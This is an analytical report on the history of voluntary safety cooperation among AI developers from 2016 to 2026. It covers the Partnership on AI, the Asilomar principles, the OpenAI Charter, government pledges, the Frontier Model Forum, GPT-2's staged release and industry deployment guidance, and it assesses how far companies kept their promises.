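# The record of AI developer cooperation initiatives, 2016 to 2026

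## What cooperation between AI developers means and how to tell whether it worked

AI developers cooperate on safety when companies competing to build the most capable AI systems promise to take the same precautions, warn each other of dangers or test their systems together. Since 2016 these companies have endorsed shared principles, founded industry bodies, made pledges to governments and tested each other's models. In September 2026 six of them signed an accord at the White House. Nearly all of this cooperation is voluntary, so a company's signature is weak evidence of what it did afterwards.

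This report concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the companies that train them, called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the main pledges of 2023 and 2024, as did some companies less involved in frontier development. All of them compete for customers, staff and investment. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose business to one that does not, so each has a reason to want its rivals to be equally cautious. Companies can also learn from their rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing can expose one company's blind spots, and that news of an accident at one company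 can help the others avoid repeating it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law enforces. Most so far concern a few practices. Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Pre-deployment testing looks for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before a model's release. It may be done by the developer or by outsiders such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The developer reports its tests and the known risks in a system card (some companies say model card), published with the model. A safety framework is a company's published general policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

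Other promises concern control of the model itself. Whoever holds a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, can run it. Some developers release the weights, making it an open-weights model that anyone can download, run and alter. Others keep the weights private, but a competitor can still attempt distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

### Five kinds of initiative

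A statement of principle declares aims, usually without a deadline or procedure. In the OpenAI Charter, for instance, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead points out that it does not define a safety-conscious project or "close".

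Membership bodies last longer than a declaration because members can keep using them to write guidance and fund research. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed technical evaluations and a public library of solutions among the forum's tasks. A self-regulatory organisation would go further by setting and enforcing rules for its own members, as FINRA does for US brokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

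When AI developers make pledges to a government, it can at least ask later what became of them. Seven companies gave the first major set to the White House in July 2023, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the pledges.

Under an information-sharing agreement, companies give each other unpublished material, such as reports of threats or of flaws in their safeguards. The FMF announced one in March 2025. Outsiders know very little about how it works.

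Joint technical work produces more evidence to inspect. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety evaluations on the other's models and published the results. They tested only models already on the market, which Felstead considers a shortcoming.

These kinds overlap. The White House pledge of July 2023 included a promise to establish or join a forum for safety standards. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* records that four of the seven signatories launched the FMF five days after the pledge was announced. The FMF later produced the information-sharing agreement. A list of initiatives can therefore count a single undertaking three times, so its length is a poor measure of how much cooperation took place.

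Antitrust law makes competitors cautious about agreements with each other, because section 1 of the US Sherman Act outlaws agreements in restraint of trade. When rivals agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the deal without weighing its benefits. A joint promise to delay a model or withhold a capability can look like such a deal whatever the motive, and federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue.

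The antitrust risk depends on the form of cooperation. Felstead sees little risk when a company pauses development on its own initiative and considerable risk when rivals sign a contract to pause. This may be one reason companies have so often made parallel promises to a government instead of binding themselves to each other. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for safety agreements but saw value in guidance from the enforcement agencies.

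The table starts in July 2023, with the first joint pledge to the White House. The Partnership on AI (2016), the Asilomar principles (2017) and the OpenAI Charter (2018) came earlier. The AI Alliance and the 2024 pledges on elections, child safety and intimate images date from the same years as the table's first rows.

| Date | Initiative | Kind | Number of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments, first round | Pledge to government | 7 |
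| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Membership body | 4 |
| September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments, second round | Pledge to government | 8 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley agreement on pre-deployment testing | Pledge to government | 4 |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Pledge to government | 16 |
| July 2024 | White House voluntary commitments, third round | Pledge to government | 1 |
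| March 2025 | Frontier Model Forum information-sharing agreement | Information-sharing agreement | 6 |
| 2025 | OpenAI–Anthropic joint evaluation | Joint technical work | 2 |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (White House accord) | Pledge to government | 6 |
| December 2026 | Deadlines under the White House accord | Pledge to government | 6 |
| Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Membership body | 3 |

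### Four questions for judging an initiative

The same four questions apply to a charter, a forum or a pledge:

1. Was the promise specific enough to check?
2. Did the signatories disclose what they did?
3. Did their conduct change, compared with before or with companies that had not signed?
4. Did the change last when it became costly?

The seventh commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the July 2023 pledge, is an example of a promise that fails at the first step. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which might be satisfied by a bigger budget, a seat at the launch meeting or a supportive memo. To score companies on the pledge, Wang and colleagues had to invent a test. A company must publicly identify such a team and show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Two of the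 16 companies passed, but a different test that was equally faithful to the wording could have produced a very different count. Other commitments were also hard to score. Two of the researchers independently judged 480 combinations of company and criterion, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them, largely because of ambiguous wording and uneven documentation.

The main promise of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 can be checked. Sixteen companies undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France, and anyone can look for the document and read its date. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies.

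A promise that is easy to check may still require little. The White House accord originally had no dates, and in December 2026 its six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. That is easy to verify, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work.

Precise wording does not ensure disclosure, because a company can keep a precise promise in private. According to Wang and colleagues, only one of the eight commitments of 2023, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish evidence. The researchers suggest that, six months after any such pledge, signatories should publish a report on what they did about each item. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. The page is useful, but it is the company's own account,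 and such accounts can be generous. Meta, for example, said it had kept the promise to share information by publicly releasing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers rejected this because they gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

A company that did what it promised may have been doing so already. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news report on the July 2023 pledge, said that the companies might already be following most of it. Showing that a promise had an effect requires comparing the company with itself at an earlier date or with similar companies that did not sign.

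Differences between members and non-members of an initiative are easy to misread. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how much of the White House pledge they had visibly fulfilled. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Membership may have helped, but it is at least as plausible that companies with large safety staffs and a habit of publishing were the ones that joined. The study also cannot show whether the pledge itself changed what companies did, because all 16 had signed it and none has a score from before.

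A company needs no special reason to keep a promise that suits its business. Promises are harder to keep when a test would delay a launch, a report would embarrass the company, or a competitor has stopped keeping its own. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

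The most demanding promise is in the Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set. Nobody can tell whether a company will keep this promise until it has a valuable model whose risks exceed those thresholds. The text also lets companies revise their approach if they explain the change publicly. A company could therefore loosen a rule shortly before it had to act on it without breaching the agreement, but the answer to the fourth question would be no.

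### Why public evidence misleads in both directions

Wang and colleagues scored companies from public documents and gave a zero wherever they found no adequate evidence. A company that kept its model weights on an isolated network and restricted access to a dozen engineers, but disclosed neither measure, would score the same as a company that did neither. Most of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. The researchers acknowledge that full disclosure of security practices could weaken security. Companies may also lack the right to release what they have shared with a government or with each other. But secrecy cannot excuse every zero, because for each security measure the researchers looked for, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

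Scores can also overstate cooperation when companies get credit for doing little or nothing. The highest average in the same study, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce audio or images, and the study counted the promise as fulfilled for the rest. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which companies also do to sell them. They all earned another for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, although the researchers could not establish that members exchanged information about risks there. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations,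 although encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The two errors do not cancel out, because they affect different promises. Unreported work is mostly on security and threats, which companies have good reasons to say little about, while the promises that earn easy credit mostly involve publications and memberships. A middling average across all the promises could therefore belong to a careful company that publishes little or a careless one that publishes a lot.

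An outsider with access to the company's records and staff could tell these cases apart. The White House accord provides for an independent external auditor at each company to assess whether its internal controls work. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board. The public will therefore learn from them only what someone decides to release.

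## 2016 to 2018: the Partnership on AI, the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter

None of the first three cooperation initiatives had an auditor, a deadline or a penalty. Five technology companies announced the Partnership on AI, a joint non-profit, in September 2016. In January 2017, attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI development. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. The Charter applied only to OpenAI, although much of it concerned how OpenAI would treat other developers.

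### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in New York on 28 September 2016. DeepMind, the London AI lab Google had bought in 2014, also took part. DeepMind (2016) said that day that the companies hoped to improve public understanding of AI and write best practices on its ethical problems. Fortune (2016) reported that each would have a representative on a ten-member board and that the body did not intend to lobby governments. The founders pledged money for several years but did not disclose the sum, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

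Apple joined in January 2017, and six directors from non-profits and universities took seats on the board. They included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts and, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017), Dario Amodei of OpenAI. OpenAI was still a non-profit, so Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became a competitor of the founding companies, held one of the seats meant to balance them. Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017) reported that Rose said she would leave if the Partnership proved toothless, and she was still a director in 2023. Another 14 non-profits became members in May 2017, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and UNICEF, according to Associations Now (2017).

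The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* are eight statements that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Most are too broad to check, such as the commitment to seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible. Part of the sixth tenet is more specific. It commits members to opposing AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, though someone would still have to decide when a member's product does that. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats, the board approves new members, and each company makes an annual contribution. The rules published there include no procedure for investigating or expelling members. There is no known case in which the Partnership held a member to a tenet.

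The Partnership's directors have no say over the findings of individual projects, which gives the staff some protection from the companies and lets the companies avoid being associated with the findings. In April 2019 the Partnership published a report urging governments to stop using algorithms to assess whether defendants should get bail. Of the big technology companies behind the Partnership, only Microsoft supported the report publicly. Quartz's *Major tech companies want to remain anonymous* says that DeepMind, Google and IBM declined to explain their silence. The guidance did not bind members, and the Partnership's confidentiality rule barred anyone from attributing a view to a particular company. A member could therefore back the report in private and continue to sell bail assessment software.

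Facial recognition was an obvious test of the human-rights tenet. Two members, Amazon and Microsoft, sold it, while three others, the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, led or supported campaigns for bans. The Partnership published an educational guide and took no position, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to US police in June 2020, but the protests then under way, the largest in American history, are a more likely explanation than the tenet.

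Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had joined about a year earlier, resigned that October. In its letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership had not changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted red lines, including a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and saw that the Partnership would never support them. The complaint about influence is more serious than the one about red lines, which is weak evidence about how members behaved because an organisation seeking a ban was always likely to be frustrated in a consensus body that included the vendors.

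Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that it had run programmes for only two years and that companies were already making incremental changes. She cited Facebook and Microsoft, which had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes. Joining a research contest does not require a company to change its products. Lyons also said work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but VentureBeat reported that she declined to name them.

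Baidu, the Chinese search company and the Partnership on AI's first Chinese member, had left a few months before. It blamed the cost of membership and recent financial pressures, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*. IndiaAI linked the exit to the deteriorating relations between the US and China at the time. Baidu said it was discussing a renewal, but neither it nor any other large Chinese developer is on the 2025 list of partners.

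The Partnership raised money quickly, then spent more than it took in for five years in a row, according to its tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
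| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025, and philanthropy supplied the rest (Partnership on AI, *PAI annual report 2025*, 2026). Its membership has held up better than its reserves. It had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024 (Partnership on AI, 2025). The 2025 list includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, but not Anthropic or xAI. The ACLU and UNICEF are still listed, but Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation no longer are.

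Most of the Partnership's current work concerns AI's effects on society. In 2025 it published on AI-generated media, workers and demographic data, and it contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its chief executive helped lead a United Nations discussion the following year (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*). For its tenth anniversary the Partnership announced a public tracker where organisations can list their efforts, and an annual report to assess whether those efforts work. In *Progress Through Partnership*, it writes that responsible AI requires "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". Its own tenets can fairly be criticised for lacking such evidence, and the tracker will still depend on what organisations choose to submit.

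### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, convened the Asilomar conference. Participants drafted principles in small groups and then debated them together. A principle was kept only if 90% of them agreed to it, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Asilomar AI Principles*. A threshold that high favours wording that hardly anyone could object to. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called the event "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity" in remarks reproduced in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

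More than a thousand AI researchers and about 1,100 other people endorsed the Asilomar principles, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk. They signed as individuals, so a chief executive's signature did not commit the company.

The fifth principle, on race avoidance, is the most relevant to rival developers. In LegiScan's copy, it reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A developer that was careful on its own would not satisfy this principle, because it requires developers to work with each other. But there were no agreed safety standards in 2017, and the principle does not specify who should write them or what cooperation would involve.

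Legislators and campaigners have made more use of the principles than companies have. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) analyses a resolution, introduced that year by an Assembly member, supporting all 23 as guiding values for AI development and policy. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* records it as enacted, but a resolution of support does not oblige a developer to do anything. According to Gin and Detlaf's *Remember the Asilomar Principles*, the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development after the release of GPT-4 also drew on the principles. No frontier developer paused, and Musk, who had signed both the principles and the letter, announced a new competitor, xAI, that July.

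No frontier developer is known to have cited the race-avoidance principle as a reason to delay a model, share a test or change a policy. OpenAI came closest 15 months after the conference, when it wrote a passage expressing the same fear of a race without mentioning Asilomar.

### The OpenAI Charter

In the Charter, OpenAI promised to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions" and to help create a global community to address the challenges of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Charter named no partners and gave no dates. OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. The Charter offers little guidance on what to do when cooperating with rivals conflicts with staying ahead of them.

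The one exception was the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, and no such agreement is publicly known.

OpenAI published most of its research in 2018, but in the Charter it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while making it more important to share safety, policy and standards research. It did go on to publish less. "GPT-4 Technical Report", from March 2023, omits the model's size, training data and training methods, and cites both safety and the competitive landscape as reasons. In the Charter, OpenAI had given only safety and security as reasons to publish less. Since secrecy about a model also helps a company against its rivals, the reduction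 is poor evidence that OpenAI was acting on principle.

OpenAI wrote the Charter as a non-profit and declared in it that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that left the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes concessions meant to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that safety comes first. OpenAI was by then worth more than $500 billion, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Standing aside for a rival, which in 2018 would have meant giving up a research programme, would by 2025 have destroyed much of what investors had paid for.

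Critics doubt that the Foundation can hold the company to its mission. *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, points out that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. One of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a director. OpenAI has also changed its mission statement six times in nine years and removed the word "safely" when it restructured (Gioino 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

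The five principles that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in April 2026 do not include the Charter's promise to stop competing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This may be more practical, since developers that slow down together put less pressure on each other. But Altman specifies no trigger for such a period, so OpenAI alone would judge when one had begun.

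Altman may have had a reason beyond commercial convenience. Euronews (2026) reported that on his blog that month he likened AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have it. Anyone who believes that would hesitate to help a single project, even a careful one, reach AGI first.

Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he doesn't mention the Charter or explain what happened to the clause. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) linked to the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website, but it would be unwise to rely on the older promise.

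### Influence on later pledges

Companies' use of the Partnership on AI's narrower guidance is better documented than their use of its tenets. By the Partnership's own account, Google DeepMind in 2022 adopted its recommendations on data enrichment, the human work of labelling and checking data for AI. Meta cited its publication norms the same year when it released the language model OPT-175B. In 2024, 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, reported how they had used its framework for AI-generated media. The Partnership also says that conversations between its members in 2019 inspired the coalition behind C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a picture or video came from. A citation is weaker evidence than a changed practice, and the Partnership has an interest in claiming credit, but outsiders can compare what these companies wrote with the guidance.

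Connections to the big safety pledges are harder to find. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum praised the Partnership on AI in their 2023 announcement and promised to explore ways of supporting it. They also took on work similar to the Partnership's first goal, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives as developing and sharing best practices in the research, development, testing and fielding of AI. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already belonged to the Partnership, but for frontier safety they set up a new body with only companies as members. This suggests they did not think the Partnership was the right place for that work.

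Neither the White House pledge of July 2023 nor the Seoul text of May 2024 mentions the Partnership, the Asilomar principles or the Charter. The White House text refers companies to a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Ideas can also spread through people. Amodei served on the Partnership's early board and later ran Anthropic, which signed both pledges, and he probably kept some ideas from those years. But a shared worry about racing is weak evidence that the earlier initiatives influenced the pledges, because anyone who watched several companies compete to build the same technology could have developed that worry independently.

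Companies in the Partnership paid contributions, and Baidu gave the expense as its reason for leaving. But there is no documented case in which a tenet or an Asilomar principle made a company give up a product or delay a model. OpenAI could have had to give up a great deal under the Charter's promise, but only if a rival had met its conditions, and OpenAI left the promise out of its new principles before that happened. Because the 2018 wording was public, Euronews could report the omission the day after Altman's principles appeared.

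## 2019 to 2023: industry guidance on publishing and deploying language models

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld most of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several coherent paragraphs. It explained the decision by quoting a prediction from its Charter, published ten months earlier, that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. Over the next four years, companies and the Partnership on AI wrote non-binding guidance on when a developer should publish a language model, who should be able to use it and under what rules.

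### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first published only a version less than a tenth that size, and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, explains that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model anyway, and hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed the risks.

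In May OpenAI began calling its approach "staged release", which means publishing a family of models gradually and studying the effects after each step. The process took nine months.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Template contract for sharing models with researchers |
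| November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

Four outside groups studied the GPT-2 models in the meantime. The University of Oregon worked on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. That August, OpenAI reported that in an early test, 72% of one group found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and found that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

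The Middlebury result was a reason to hold the full model back, but OpenAI gave more weight to a second Cornell study, in which readers scored the credibility of the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small increase between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A weakness of this reasoning is that if a developer compares each model only with the one it has just released, every release can look harmless, even if the last model is very different from the first.

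OpenAI also monitored online forums for misuse and found people discussing it but no sign of anyone carrying it out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full report on the release, attributes the discussion to the media attention that followed the first announcement. It also acknowledges that forums reveal little about skilled groups, such as those backed by states, which were the most likely to have the means and motive for misuse. The finding of minimal misuse is therefore evidence mainly about amateurs.

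Several developers showed similar caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of their model, GROVER. Hugging Face, which makes language software, decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. In August OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as its biggest one. That month two researchers from Brown University published a model of that size, partly to show that doing so was feasible. Nvidia had meanwhile trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2, and by November other developers had released models larger than OpenAI's. OpenAI then published the full GPT-2, saying it had kept to its original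 plan so that others could study a complete staged release.

These cases are the best evidence from the period that one developer's restraint influenced others. But developers gave up little revenue by holding back in 2019, when hardly anyone made money from language models. Restraint was also hard to coordinate. OpenAI spoke to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it often didn't know whom to contact at other organisations, and the conversations touched on proprietary systems. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that AI developers build better channels for discussing unreleased work, since the effect of withholding a model depends on whether others publish one like it.

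Opinion outside OpenAI was divided. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership on AI's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, one of the two from Brown, argued that withholding the model did more to slow work on countermeasures than to stop replication. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them, but took no side on whether it should have withheld the model.

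### The Partnership on AI's publication norms

OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a discussion on publication norms in March 2019 and started a joint project that June. It led to Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which has two recommendations for each of three groups:

- Researchers should report what their work adds, what harm it might lead to and how much computing power it used. They should also make a habit of discussing such harm with colleagues.
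- Research leaders should review possible harm while a project is still an idea, and commend staff who point it out.
- Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences. A separate panel with broader expertise should decide what to do about dangerous papers, for instance by redacting parts or restricting access to code.

The separate panel was a sensible precaution, because authors would learn to describe fewer risks if journals rejected papers over the risks they described. The Partnership also warned that companies might draw attention to minor risks to distract from those in their core business. It noted that some companies already reviewed their research internally but rarely published the details.

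Some members had tried out the early work by late 2019. Solaiman and colleagues give Salesforce's decision to publish its language model CTRL as an example. The process could therefore end in publication, and it did not require Salesforce to give anything up.

By 2021 the larger problem was that language models were becoming products, and OpenAI did not need a journal's approval to sell access to one. The Partnership acknowledged that the industry had no common protocols for deployment and that organisations' actions sometimes seemed to conflict. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who got early access to a model, which would give auditors less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Developers continued to choose their own testers, as OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2.

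### The joint recommendations of 2022

In June 2022 OpenAI, AI21 Labs and the Canadian developer Cohere published deployment guidance of their own. All three sold access to their language models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) contains seven recommendations under three headings.

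| Heading | Recommendation | Examples in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit misuse | Publish rules on use | Ban spam, fraud and the classification of people by protected characteristics |
| Prohibit misuse | Enforce them | Rate limits, content filters, approval of applications, monitoring |
| Mitigate unintentional harm | Reduce harmful behaviour | Evaluate models, reduce bias in training data, train on human feedback |
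| Mitigate unintentional harm | Document weaknesses | Report bias or a tendency to write insecure code |
| Collaborate with stakeholders | Build diverse teams and seek broad input | None |
| Collaborate with stakeholders | Disclose lessons about safety and misuse | None |
| Collaborate with stakeholders | Treat workers in the supply chain with respect | Let people who label data opt out of a task |

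Outsiders can check whether a company has published rules or a list of weaknesses, but enforcement and working conditions are much harder to check, and the recommendations included no provision for reporting on either. The text was presented as preliminary and was expected to change significantly.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and two research centres, at Georgetown and Stanford, issued statements of support. VentureBeat wrote that the endorsements might indicate an emerging consensus, since five companies building commercial language models had written or backed the text. But none of the supporters promised to follow it. Percy Liang, the director of the Stanford centre, praised the text as a first step and said that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. Three companies had written the norms without the academics and civil society groups that he wanted to involve.

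Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Hugging Face are not among the supporters. The list of companies asked for support was not disclosed, so these absences are not evidence that anyone refused. However, companies that released model weights had a practical reason to be less interested. The text was written in the hope that it would apply to open models too, but a developer cannot limit or monitor the use of a model that runs on someone else's computer.

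### How OpenAI's enforcement changed

OpenAI already did most of what the text recommended on misuse. When it opened its API in June 2020, it started with a small group of users, reviewed what they planned to build and limited how much they could generate. It ended the waiting list in November 2021, citing progress with safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). By the following March it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse its GPT-3 model, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI had worried most about political disinformation and had capped the length of outputs to prevent it, but much of the misuse was of kinds it had not expected, such as racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products. A trial showed that the cap had little effect on violations.

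The joint text included approval of applications before launch as an enforcement measure, but OpenAI dropped this less than five months later. From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval as long as they complied with the policies, according to the notice quoted in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register applications. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records this change and the switch to automated and manual monitoring.

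OpenAI said the change would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce friction for developers, according to another forum thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. This is plausible because monitoring shows what a product does, not just what its developer intends, which is all an application form can show. But monitoring usually catches misuse after it has started. Outsiders would need figures from before and after the change to know which system worked better. OpenAI had said in March that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

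Dropping approval was also consistent with the joint text, which lists approval only as a measure that enforcement "may include". A company could therefore replace its strictest check with a lighter one and still follow the recommendation.

OpenAI has kept publishing and revising its rules. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, so some prior review remains. The update also clarifies a ban on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them. That ban protects OpenAI's business, which is a reason to expect companies to keep usage rules even if no one recommends them.

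OpenAI's changelog makes its rules unusually easy to track over time. The joint text does not describe how Cohere or AI21 enforced their rules, so OpenAI may not have been typical of the three companies.

### The Partnership's deployment guidance of 2023

The Partnership on AI returned to the subject with a broader group, and more than 40 institutions contributed to its guidance. The working group included staff from Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and researchers from bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Partnership published the first version for comment on 24 October 2023, a week before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park (Partnership on AI, 2023).

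*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2023) contains 22 guidelines, on subjects ranging from security to the pay of data workers. How many apply depends on what a model can do and how its developer releases it. The guidance divides models into three levels of capability. Specialised models do one narrow job, such as generating music. Advanced models include chatbots, image generators and some scientific models. Frontier models significantly exceed the state of the art.

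There are also four types of release: publishing the weights, offering access through an API or website, releasing a model for research, and keeping it inside the company. Each guideline has baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and many have further recommended practices.

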